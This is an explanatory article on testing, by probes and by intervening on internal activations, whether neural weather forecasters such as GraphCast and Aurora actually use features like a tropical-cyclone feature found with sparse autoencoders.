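# Testing by intervention whether a neural forecaster uses its internal abstractions

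## Neural forecasters, their activations and the question of what they use

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts the next state of a system from its recent states. It learns from past records, with no equations of physics written into it. In weather forecasting, such networks now compete with physics-based models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made a neural forecaster operational alongside its physical model in February 2025 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*).

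One of the best-studied examples is GraphCast, from Google DeepMind. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found a pattern in its internal numbers that becomes active over tropical cyclones, the storms called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. The pattern followed Hurricane Ida to landfall in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis across the Pacific in 2019. GraphCast's hurricane forecast may depend on that pattern, or the pattern may be a by-product that rises and falls with the storm while the forecast depends on other numbers. Both possibilities produce the same maps on ordinary weather, so researchers deliberately change the pattern inside the running network and see whether the forecast changes as it should if the pattern represents a hurricane. This kind of change is called an intervention.

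The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer what a neural network computes. Bereska and Gavves (2024) review the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Researchers developed most of its tools while studying language models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that they have not yet applied these tools extensively to weather.

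### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. A reanalysis estimates past weather by combining a physical model with historical observations, so it has values even where nobody took a measurement. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) developed GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 and kept later years for testing.

GraphCast takes two ERA5 states as input, the current one and the one six hours earlier. Each state covers the globe with a grid of 1,038,240 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values, with five for the surface (temperature, two components of wind, sea-level pressure and precipitation) and six for the atmosphere at each of 37 pressure levels. GraphCast also receives a few inputs that don't need to be forecast, such as incoming sunlight, the time of day and year, and a map of land and sea.

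An encoder moves this information from the grid, whose points crowd together at the poles, onto a mesh with nearly even spacing. The mesh starts as an icosahedron with 12 corners. Splitting each triangular face into four, six times over, gives 40,962 nodes. The mesh keeps the long edges of all the coarser versions as well as the short edges of the finest one, so information can cross an ocean in a few steps. Most of the nodes added later lack the long-range connections that the earliest ones have.

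Then come 16 layers of message passing. Write $h_i^l$ for the vector of numbers at node $i$ after layer $l$, and $e_{j\to i}^l$ for the vector on the edge from node $j$ to node $i$. Each layer computes

$$h_i^{l+1} = h_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{node}}\Big(h_i^l,\ \sum_{j\to i} \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{edge}}\big(e_{j\to i}^l,\, h_j^l,\, h_i^l\big)\Big),$$

where each MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and every message-passing layer has its own weights. In words, each edge computes a message from the nodes at its two ends, each node sums the messages that arrive, and the layer adds the result to what the node already held. A change to one node's vector after layer 8 therefore stays in the running sum, and it has eight more layers in which to spread to other nodes.

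A decoder brings the result back to the grid, with each grid point drawing on the three mesh nodes around it. Its output is a change, $\hat{Y}^t$, which GraphCast adds to the latest state to get the weather six hours ahead:

$$\hat{X}^{t+1} = X^t + \hat{Y}^t.$$

For a longer forecast, GraphCast takes its own prediction as the newest input and repeats the computation. This is called a rollout, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. From the third step on, both input states are GraphCast's own predictions, so an early error or a researcher's early alteration affects every later step.

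Training adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between forecast and ERA5, at first over one step and later over as many as twelve. The training objective has no term for hurricanes, and they are not among the 227 variables. To find storms in the forecasts, Lam and colleagues had to run a separate tracking algorithm over the predicted wind, pressure and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level). If GraphCast has an internal representation of hurricanes, it arose while the model was learning to predict fields of numbers.

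*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) presents Aurora, a forecaster with 1.3 billion parameters. Aurora cuts the weather fields into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. The tokens then pass through transformer blocks, where tokens in the same neighbourhood exchange information by attention instead of along the edges of a mesh. Aurora makes long forecasts by the same kind of rollout.

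### Activations, neurons and directions

An activation is the vector $h$ that a layer computes for one node (or, in Aurora, one token). In GraphCast it has 512 entries, so one layer produces about 21 million numbers in one six-hour step. The designers did not assign a meaning to any of these numbers.

The meaning of an entry can also change with depth. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, turned the intermediate states of the forecasters GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather back into weather maps. Because states at different depths do not share a consistent set of coordinates, the researchers trained transformations to align them with the coordinates the decoder uses. A description of a pattern in GraphCast therefore has to include the layer, which for the hurricane pattern is layer 8, halfway through the network.

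The obvious way to start reading an activation is one entry, or neuron, at a time. Some neurons respond to one concept, as early interpretability researchers hoped, but many respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. There are at least two reasons to expect this. A network's concepts generally don't have to line up with individual neurons, so it may store a concept as a combination of many. It may also store more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

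A small made-up case shows how superposition could work. Suppose a layer had two neurons and had to record three things: a hurricane, a cold front and a heatwave. It could give them three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$(1,\ 0),\qquad (-0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

When only one of the three concepts is present at a node, the pair of numbers identifies it. The first neuron alone can't always do so, because it is non-zero for all three and has the same value for the front and the heatwave. If those two occur together, their vectors add up to roughly $(-1, 0)$, which points directly away from "hurricane", so measuring along the hurricane direction gives a strong negative signal even though no hurricane is present. This interference is the scheme's drawback, but it stays low when most concepts are absent most of the time. A space of many dimensions also has far more room,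 since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

On this picture, a direction is a better unit than a single neuron. A direction is a vector $d$ of length one in the space of activations, and a single neuron is the special case in which $d$ has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. For hurricanes in GraphCast, the best single neuron at layer 8 reaches 0.01 on a detection score from 0 to 1, while the best direction that MacMillan and Ouellette found reaches 0.48.

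### The sparse autoencoder

Finding useful directions among the infinitely many in a 512-dimensional space is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary direction $d_f$ is a feature, and its strength at a given node is $a_f$. The version that MacMillan and Ouellette used works in two steps. An encoder computes a strength for every feature and keeps only the $k$ largest:

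$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big).$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b$ is a learned constant vector, and TopK sets every strength outside the top $k$ to zero. A linear decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f.$$

The rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ never matches $h$ exactly. The difference, $h - \hat{h}$, is the reconstruction error, and training adjusts the encoder, the constant and the dictionary to make its squared size small. Every $d_f$ must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink a strength and lengthen the direction to compensate, and the size of $a_f$ would mean little. MacMillan and Ouellette added a smaller penalty to revive "dead" features, those that had not been in the top $k$ for five million activations in a row.

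For layer 8 of GraphCast, each activation has 512 numbers, the dictionary has 4,096 features, and $k = 32$ features are active at each node. The training data came from running GraphCast for a single step on every six-hourly ERA5 state from 1979 to 2019, which gives 2.39 billion activations per layer. The dictionary is therefore fitted to what GraphCast computes from real weather data. In a long rollout, GraphCast works from its own predictions, which is a slightly different setting.

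The autoencoder receives no labels, so MacMillan and Ouellette identified feature 3243 in its dictionary as the hurricane feature by comparing the feature's strength with records of where storms had been.

The 4,096 features depend partly on the researchers' choices and partly on chance, so it would be a mistake to treat them as parts that GraphCast itself is built from. MacMillan and Ouellette tried dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features, with 16 to 256 active at once, and suspect that a single cyclone feature splits into several regional ones in the larger dictionaries. Chance matters because, with eight times as many directions as dimensions, the same activation has many possible decompositions. Liu and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on layer 8 from different random starting points and found cyclone-related features in all five, but not the same ones. In each autoencoder,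 the information about a storm's position, intensity and pressure pattern was spread over several features. Some of the information GraphCast needs for its forecast may also be in the reconstruction error, which no feature describes.

### Four claims about a labelled feature

To say that GraphCast "has a hurricane feature" can mean at least four things, and people often run them together:

- Presence: the activations contain information about where hurricanes are.
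- Use: the forecast depends on the feature.
- Use under the label: the forecast depends on the feature as a representation of a hurricane, and not of something that merely tends to accompany one.
- Truth about the atmosphere: real hurricanes develop in the way that the feature's role in the network suggests.

Interventions bear on use and on use under the label. They never by themselves bear on how the atmosphere works.

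Presence is the easiest to establish and, for a forecaster, the least surprising. The input already contains the storm, as an area of low pressure and strong wind that a tracking algorithm can find. Because each layer of GraphCast adds to the vectors it receives, there is no particular reason for that information to be lost, and Liu and colleagues found cyclone-related features at all 16 layers. They write that their comparisons "establish correspondence rather than use".

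A feature can carry information that later layers don't use. Those layers respond to some directions in the activation and hardly at all to others, so if $d_f$ is among the ignored directions, changing $a_f$ will hardly change the forecast. Natural weather doesn't reveal this, because in a real hurricane the feature, the pressure signal and dozens of other patterns all change together. An intervention changes one of them alone. Conversely, a model can use a feature that matches no named atmospheric quantity. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, removed such a feature from GraphCast, one that stays fixed to the same mesh nodes whatever the weather, and the global forecast got worse.

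It is harder to show that a forecaster uses a feature as the concept its label names. MacMillan and Ouellette themselves note that a feature mostly active around hurricanes might only be marking places where vorticity, the local spin of the air, passes some threshold at middle latitudes. Strengthening such a feature could well deepen a predicted hurricane, because hurricanes spin. That would show that GraphCast uses the feature, but not whether "hurricane" is the right label for it. Deciding between the two labels requires a case where they lead to different predictions, such as a strongly spinning storm that is not a tropical cyclone. The labels are also weaker than they sound. When Gu and Last call a feature "ascent", they mean that it tends to be active where air in the middle of the atmosphere is rising unusually strongly, and they say that this does not make it an estimate of the rising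 motion.

Even a perfect account of how GraphCast works would not, by itself, explain the atmosphere. A network can forecast well by exploiting regularities in its training data that have little to do with the physical cause. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a version of Aurora that predicts air pollution. The model's forecasts score well against those of a conventional chemistry model, yet it produces combinations of related gases that are chemically inconsistent. ERA5 also differs from the real atmosphere. For the seven cyclones that Gu and Last studied, its lowest pressures are more than 40 hectopascals (hPa) higher than the best measurements, because the reanalysis is too coarse to resolve the centre of an intense storm. An intervention that brings GraphCast's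 hurricane closer to ERA5 may still leave it far from the real one, so a claim about real hurricanes needs separate support from observations and physical theory.

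## What correlations between activations and weather can show

The easiest way to study a feature is to observe the network without changing it. Researchers run GraphCast on past weather, store the activations, and look for patterns in them that correlate with something in the weather records. Often they use a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a labelled quantity from the stored activations. Probes were already common in language-model research when *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) applied them to rainfall mechanisms in a forecasting network. All such methods give evidence that a feature is present in the activations, but they don't show that the network uses it, as even a network with only two inner variables can illustrate.

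### A probe for tropical cyclones

To find a feature that followed tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette took a crowdsourced data set that marks cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) and blocking events (stalled pressure patterns) on weather maps. They transferred the cyclone masks for 2019 to 2021 onto GraphCast's mesh, so that every node at every six-hourly step had a label $y_i$, 1 inside a cyclone and 0 elsewhere. Then they fitted a separate logistic probe to each feature:

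$$p_i = \sigma(w\,a_{f,i} + c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a_{f,i}$ is the strength of feature $f$ at node $i$, and $p_i$ is the probe's output, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $c$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\frac{1}{2N_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\log p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}\log(1-p_i),$$

where $N_1$ is the number of cyclone nodes and $N_0$ the number of others.

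Cyclone nodes are rare, with about 10,000 negatives for every positive. Under an ordinary average, a probe could reach a low loss by giving every node a probability near zero. The weights above prevent this by giving each class half of the total weight in the loss. Because of this weighting, $p$ is not the actual probability of a cyclone. A well-fitted probe gives $p = 0.5$ where the feature's strength is equally common inside and outside cyclones, but the actual probability at such a node is only about 1 in 10,000.

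The detection score of 0.48 for feature 3243, the hurricane feature, is an F1 score. It combines the cyclone nodes found (TP), the false alarms (FP) and the cyclone nodes missed (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

This metric ignores the nodes where the probe correctly reports no cyclone. That is useful because only one node in 10,000 has a cyclone, so a probe that never reported one would still be 99.99% accurate.

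Very different detectors can score 0.48. With 100 cyclone nodes among a million others, a probe that finds 90 of the cyclone nodes and raises 185 false alarms scores 0.48, and so does one that finds 33 and raises 4. We can't tell from the score alone which kind feature 3243 is. The score is far above chance, though, since a detector that fires everywhere would score 0.0002. The best single neuron's 0.01 is also above chance, but a neuron with that score that finds 50 of the 100 cyclone nodes also raises 9,850 false alarms, so it has no practical value as a cyclone detector.

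Some of the error may come from the labels. Transferring a mask from the weather grid to the mesh leaves nodes along the mask's edge with values between 0 and 1, and MacMillan and Ouellette counted all of those nodes as cyclone-free. At the stated ratio, only about four of the 40,962 nodes have a cyclone label at a typical time, so moving a mask's edge by one node can greatly change the score.

The gap between 0.48 and 0.01 shows that no single neuron marks cyclones. The 512 neurons together still contain the information, because the sparse autoencoder computes feature 3243 from their activations. A probe that reads all 512 activations might find a good direction without an autoencoder.

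For atmospheric rivers, a single neuron scored 0.30, better than the best feature from one of the autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this is because atmospheric rivers correlate strongly with the amount of water vapour. For blocking events, no feature in any of their dictionaries scored above 0.1. GraphCast might still contain information about blocking that a single-feature probe would miss, because it is spread over several features or lost in the reconstruction error.

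### Sea ice and the untrained network

GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, yet its feature 1710 follows the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year, and feature 1437 follows the Antarctic ice. MacMillan and Ouellette compared both features with the extents in the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's Sea Ice Index. They suggest that the network infers the ice from the rest of the weather, but add that they "demonstrate only correlation here" and that a fuller account would need a causal analysis.

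GraphCast receives the time of year, a map of land and sea, and the air temperature near the surface, so a feature that becomes active over very cold polar ocean would follow the ice edge quite well even if nothing in GraphCast represented ice as such. A partial test, still without editing anything, would be to remove the average seasonal cycle from both the feature's activation and the ice record, then check whether the feature is unusually weak in years with unusually little ice. If it is, the time of year can't fully explain the correlation, although temperature still could.

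MacMillan and Ouellette checked how much structure comes from the weather data alone by training another sparse autoencoder on activations from an untrained GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, because the input has those cycles and random weights mix the input without removing them. A seasonal cycle in a feature of the trained network is therefore poor evidence that training produced the cycle.

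The 20 most active features in the trained GraphCast followed atmospheric phenomena more closely than the 20 most active in the random network, which mostly stayed over particular regions of the globe. This comparison is qualitative. Running the cyclone probe on the random network could provide a quantitative one, since a score near zero would show that the trained network's score of 0.48 depends on training.

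### Testing labels against rotated weather

With thousands of features and several weather variables, some features will match a variable by accident. Gu and Last built a labelling procedure that allows for this. For feature $f$ and weather field $m$, they calculated the average standardised anomaly at the places and times where the feature is active:

$$A_{f,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{(i,t):\, f \text{ active}}\left(\frac{m_{i,t} - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}\right),$$

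where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the field's global mean and standard deviation. A value of 2 for ascent means that, where the feature is active, the air rises on average two standard deviations faster than the global mean. They computed this over 24 separate periods of reanalysis. The candidate label is the field with the largest value of $|A_{f,m}|$.

A feature can have a high score for a trivial reason. One that is active only in the tropics will score highly for humidity because the tropics are humid. To test for this, Gu and Last rotated the features in longitude relative to the weather, in 127 different ways, and recalculated the scores. Rotation keeps the size, shape and latitude of the area where a feature is active, but breaks its match with the weather of the moment. If a tropical feature scores just as high after rotation, latitude explains the score. Gu and Last used the rotated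 scores to calculate a p-value for each real score, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5 per cent. To check that one field clearly matched best, they also required the gap between a feature's highest and second-highest field scores to exceed 95 per cent of the gaps that rotation produced.

They then ran the whole procedure on data with no true match between features and fields, and it still labelled 2.7 per cent of the features. This figure is the share of features that get a label when no label is correct, not the share of labels that are wrong. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, it means about 110 accidental labels. With the same number of accidental labels on real weather, 11 per cent of the labels would be wrong if the procedure labelled 1,000 features, and more than a third if it labelled only 300.

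Rotation can't rule out correlations that come from geography. It moves a feature off its continent as well as off its weather, so a feature that is always active over the Amazon could correlate more strongly with humidity than its rotated versions do, just because the Amazon is more humid than most places at that latitude. The calibrated labels also cover only four fields: low-level vorticity, humidity at 600 hPa, ascent, and wind shear (the change of wind with height). A feature that follows another quantity that usually accompanies ascent will therefore be labelled "ascent".

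### Component maps and intermediate decoding

Researchers can also start from the activations, using principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting each location's position along a component gives a weather-like map. For the air-pollution version of Aurora, Hu and colleagues show the first three components as the red, green and blue of a single image.

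Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, applied the method to a small version of Aurora. They summarised its activations over the United States during 2005 by their mean, standard deviation and root mean square. The first component accounted for 24.1 per cent of the variance and separated winter from summer. The 17 stormy days were scattered among 30 calm ones, and the two distributions overlapped even along the direction joining the group averages. The sample is small, and a storm covers little of the United States. Aurora may well represent storms in directions that contribute little to the total variance. The method ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which can be quite different from how much the forecast depends on them.

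*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* fits components to activations from smaller areas. In a small version of GraphCast, it used the nodes within 20 degrees of a low-pressure trough over North America, then mapped the first component over the whole globe. The map showed a negative patch to the west of that trough and a positive one to the east, and other troughs in the northern middle latitudes had the same pattern. In a June case from another year, centred on an Atlantic trough, the patches tilted the opposite way and the pattern was weaker elsewhere. When the components were fitted around the Sahel instead, the first one followed humidity at low latitudes but no longer matched it at around 50 degrees. The paper presents these patterns as hypotheses for further investigation.

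Intermediate decoding produces maps in familiar units such as metres per second. LMU Munich's *Improved interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2025) explains that the method is adapted from the logit lens, which is used on language models. The logit lens sends the state of a middle layer straight to the network's final stage to see which next word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In a forecaster, intermediate decoding sends the state after layer 8 straight to the decoder and plots the resulting forecast.

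Done literally, this works badly. Beylich and colleagues found unphysically large values and artefacts in the shape of the model's internal structure, especially from early layers. Their trained alignment step, called a translator, therefore comes first:

$$\hat{X}_l = \mathrm{decoder}(W_l h^l + b_l).$$

The matrix $W_l$ and the vector $b_l$ are the same at every location. For GraphCast, they were trained on 1,170 forecasts from 2020 to bring the translated state as close as possible to the full network's state after its last layer.

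With translators, GraphCast's forecast improves gradually over its 16 layers, but much of the forecast exists before the first layer. When Beylich and colleagues skipped all 16 and used only the encoder and decoder, the squared error for most variables was between 30 and 70 per cent of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. The predicted changes in 500 hPa geopotential had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the full forecast, even though the mesh nodes can't exchange information without the layers. Early layers make broad corrections of up to about 300 m²/s² in geopotential, and late layers make finer ones of about 40 m²/s².

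This is closer to the network's own processing than an ordinary probe, because the decoder is part of GraphCast. But the translator is a trained regression, so it can use anything in the middle state that helps predict the final state, including numbers that the skipped layers would have ignored. If a cyclone appears in the map decoded after layer 8, a linear translation can recover it from that layer, but this doesn't show which direction layers 9 to 16 use to forecast it. In their slides on the work, Beylich and colleagues list the lack of direct access to interpretable features as a limitation.

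### Why readable information may go unused

Researchers can easily mistake evidence that a feature is readable from a model's activations for evidence that the model uses it. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained linear probes on Aurora's encoder using less than three days of data from July 2024. The probe for land and sea was 99.89 per cent accurate. The land–sea mask is one of Aurora's inputs, so we would expect the encoder's output to retain it. Richards and Balan go further and conclude that the model "heavily relies on this feature".

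Their evidence that Aurora relies on the mask is a wide separation between land and sea along the probe's direction, and a 98 per cent correlation between each activation's position along that direction and the probability the probe computes from that position. Both correlated quantities come from the probe, and the calculation doesn't use Aurora's forecast, so the correlation would be strong whether or not Aurora's later layers used the mask.

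A toy network makes the problem concrete. Suppose it has two inner variables at each node, $h_1$ for strong spin and $h_2$ for moist air, each either 0 or 1. It forecasts how far the central pressure of a storm will fall:

$$y = 10\,h_1 + 0\,h_2 \quad \text{(in hPa)}.$$

Spin and moisture usually occur together. Among 100 nodes, 45 have both, 45 have neither, five have only spin, and five have only moisture, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

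| Nodes | Spin $h_1$ | Moisture $h_2$ | Forecast fall (hPa) | Forecast with $h_2$ set to 0 | Forecast with $h_1$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe can read spin and moisture perfectly from this network because each has its own variable. We can also train a logistic probe to detect "deepening storm", the 50 nodes where the forecast fall is 10 hPa, from moisture alone. The best fit is $w = 4.39$ and $c = -2.20$, which gives $p = 0.9$ at moist nodes and $p = 0.1$ at dry ones. The probe flags 50 nodes, 45 of them correctly, for an F1 score of 0.90. This is nearly twice the score of GraphCast's hurricane feature, even though moisture has no effect on this network's forecast.

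An ablation separates the two variables at once. Setting $h_2$ to zero at every node changes none of the 100 forecasts. Setting $h_1$ to zero removes the predicted fall at all 50 nodes that had one. (Zero is only one of several values a researcher can put in place of the original.)

Careful observation would also have worked in this example, because the ten nodes where spin and moisture differ show that the forecast follows spin. If the correlation were 1, there would be no such nodes, and no amount of natural data could show which of the two the forecast follows. GraphCast falls somewhere between these two cases.

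A feature can also be unused for one output but used for another. If the toy network also predicted rainfall as $4h_2$, removing moisture would change the rainfall forecast but not the pressure forecast. GraphCast predicts 227 variables, so a feature could matter for one of them and appear unused in a test that measures another.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Language researchers ran into these problems first. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself, using little information from the network. To check for this, they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones, its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network. They called the difference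 between the two accuracies selectivity, and found that simple linear probes tended to be more selective than probes with a hidden layer.

Memorisation is not much of a worry for the cyclone probe, which has only two adjustable numbers. It matters more for the land–sea probe, because the land–sea map never changes and Aurora also receives each location's position. Training a probe on a made-up map with equally smooth boundaries would show how much of the 99.89 per cent a probe can get from position alone. But a control task only tests whether the information is present in the activations. The moisture probe in the toy network would pass one even though the network doesn't use the variable it reads.

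Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property that can be read from its activations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT. They removed the direction the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could read the property. Then they ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting missing words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

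In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on tasks for which certain linguistic properties were of no help, and probes could still predict those properties from the models' activations well above chance. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that a probe tends to use any feature that correlates with its target, so removing the probe's direction can leave part of the concept in place and damage other information.

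In the toy network, a mistake in choosing a direction from correlations carries over into the intervention. Suppose a probe for spin, trained on imperfect data, yields the direction $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ instead of $(1,\ 0)$ because moisture helps predict spin in that data. Removing that direction from a node with spin but no moisture changes $(1,\ 0)$ to $(0.36,\ -0.48)$, so the network still forecasts a fall of 3.6 hPa. At a node with moisture but no spin, $(0,\ 1)$ becomes $(-0.48,\ 0.64)$, and the network forecasts a rise of 4.8 hPa. A researcher who believed that the direction stood for spin alone would conclude that spin matters at a node that has none.

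### Features that match and never switch on

Matches to the features of sparse autoencoders can mislead in another way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studied this in a small artificial network whose true concepts are known. The network had to store 32 concepts in eight numbers, and it kept 22 and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 features on those eight numbers and matched each concept to the feature with the closest direction. A common standard counts a concept as recovered if the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions, is at least 0.90.

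Bal then tested the matches by intervention, presenting each concept on its own, setting the matched feature to zero and measuring the change in the output. A match was causally inert if the feature was never active, because setting it to zero could then change nothing. The matches for 2 of the 22 concepts were inert in a good autoencoder, both with a cosine above 0.9999, compared with 17 in a deliberately poor one.

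The abstract overstates that last figure by describing it as "up to 77%" of the features that pass the 0.90 standard. The 17 are out of all 22 nearest matches, including those that fell short of 0.90. When Bal repeated the experiment with a stricter, reproducible training procedure and counted only the matches that passed, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor autoencoder and again 2 of 22 in the good one. The number of passing matches in the poor autoencoder had risen to 18 from an average of two or three in the earlier runs. The repeat used only one training run per autoencoder, so the evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for how often it occurs.

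The two cases in the good autoencoder arise because the network stored concepts 1 and 8 in exactly opposite directions, which saves space when both are rare. The autoencoder learned one feature for the line they share. Its encoder allows only positive strengths, so the feature is active whenever concept 1 is present and never for concept 8. Concept 8 still gets an almost perfect score because the matching ignores signs. Removing the feature has no effect on concept 8, but pushing the activation in the direction opposite to the feature's moves concept 8's output 310 times as much as it moves the other outputs on average. The feature is therefore "inert" for concept 8 only when it is removed, and it still works well for steering.

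Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 small, with 83 hand-written concepts and a much looser standard of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed. One of them matched a feature that never became active for that concept, but seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

The labels for GraphCast's features mostly avoid this problem. MacMillan and Ouellette's probe takes a feature's strength as input, and Gu and Last average the weather over places where a feature is active, so neither method can label a feature for something that never activates it. Feature 3243 does activate in hurricanes. The remaining doubt, which the toy network with spin and moisture also raised, is whether the later layers use it.

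### Finding candidates

Probes are still the sensible place to start, mainly because they need less computation than interventions. Once the activations are on disk, fitting a probe to each of 4,096 features requires no further forecasts. Testing the same features by intervention, one at a time on seven storms, would take 28,672 rollouts for a single value of the scaling factor. Probing first leaves only a handful of features to test this way.

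Probes also avoid a problem with edits, because they use natural activations, the states that GraphCast reaches when it processes real weather. An edit may push the network into a state it would never otherwise reach, which makes it hard to know whether the response is relevant to ordinary forecasts. Correlations can also rule out labels with little effort. If a supposed hurricane feature were inactive during most hurricanes and active in fair weather, there would be little reason to test that label with an edit.

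Searching by label can find only features related to the chosen labels. A probe for cyclones or humidity would not have found the mesh-bound feature that GraphCast's global forecast depends on. Labels did supply useful candidates for storms, which Gu and Last used to choose feature 2401, associated with rising air, and feature 3316, associated with low-level spin, for experiments on seven tropical cyclones.

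## What an intervention on activations is and what it can prove

Changing a candidate such as feature 3243 during a forecast takes one line of arithmetic. Choosing its new value and what to measure afterwards is harder, because those choices determine which conclusions the result can support.

### The effect of an edit

Cut the forecaster in two after some layer, say layer 8. The first part turns the weather $X$ into activations $h$, and the second part turns those into a forecast:

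$$h = G(X), \qquad \hat{X} = K(h, r).$$

$r$ stands for everything other than $h$ that crosses the cut. In GraphCast, that includes the mesh edge vectors and the latest weather state, to which the model adds the decoder's output. An intervention replaces $h$ with an edited version $\tilde{h}$ and leaves $r$ unchanged.

A whole forecast is too much to compare at once, so the researcher also picks an output measure $m$, such as the lowest sea-level pressure near the storm's centre. The effect of the edit is

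$$E = m\big(K(\tilde{h}, r)\big) - m\big(K(h, r)\big).$$

If the unedited forecast has a central pressure of 960 hPa and the edited one has 952 hPa, the effect is −8 hPa.

This effect is free of the confounding that made moisture look important in the toy network of spin and moisture, because the researcher sets the value and nothing in the weather decides which forecasts get the edit. The two runs share the same input and weights, and the rest of the computation is deterministic, so any difference between the forecasts comes from the edit. (If a forecaster draws random numbers, both runs need the same draws.) A researcher can run GraphCast on the same hurricane with and without the edit, whereas a medical trial has to compare groups of patients because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers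 can measure and set a network's variables exactly, which they can't do with the weather.

So $E$ is a fact about GraphCast, but only for one input, one edit and one output measure. It can still be interpreted in more than one way. Removing a feature may change the output by 8 hPa if the feature is set to zero, but by 2 hPa if it is set to its average. The direction $d_f$ may represent moisture as well as the spin in its label. Because the later layers are non-linear, halving an edit may not halve its effect. A large edit may also produce an activation that no real weather would produce.

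### Ways to edit an activation

Most edits to a feature replace its strength $a_f$ with a new value $a_f'$, which changes the activation to

$$\tilde{h} = h + (a_f' - a_f)\,d_f.$$

The edits differ in where the new value comes from, and therefore in what they test.

| Edit | New strength $a_f'$ | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Whether the forecast depends on the feature being active |
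| Mean ablation | $\bar{a}_f$, its average over many inputs | Whether it matters that the feature differs from its average |
| Resample ablation | Its strength on another input | Whether this input's value matters, compared with another natural value |
| Scaling | $s\,a_f$ | How the forecast responds as the feature gets stronger or weaker |
| Adding the direction | $a_f + \delta$ | Whether the direction can push the forecast one way, even where the feature was silent |
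| Interchange | Its strength on a chosen input | Whether the forecast changes as the difference between the two inputs predicts |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a neuron normally varies between 40 and 42, we learn little about what that variation does by setting the neuron to zero. For a sparse autoencoder's features, however, zero is the usual value, since only 32 of the 4,096 are active at any node of GraphCast. The hurricane feature is inactive over most of the globe, so its average is close to zero and the two ablations should give similar results. They can give very different results for a feature that is always active at the same nodes, such as the mesh-bound one that Gu and Last removed. Mean ablation with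 a separate average for each node removes only the feature's changes with the weather, while zero ablation also removes its constant level, which the later layers may rely on.

Scaling can also work relative to an average:

$$a_f' = \bar{a}_f + s\,(a_f - \bar{a}_f).$$

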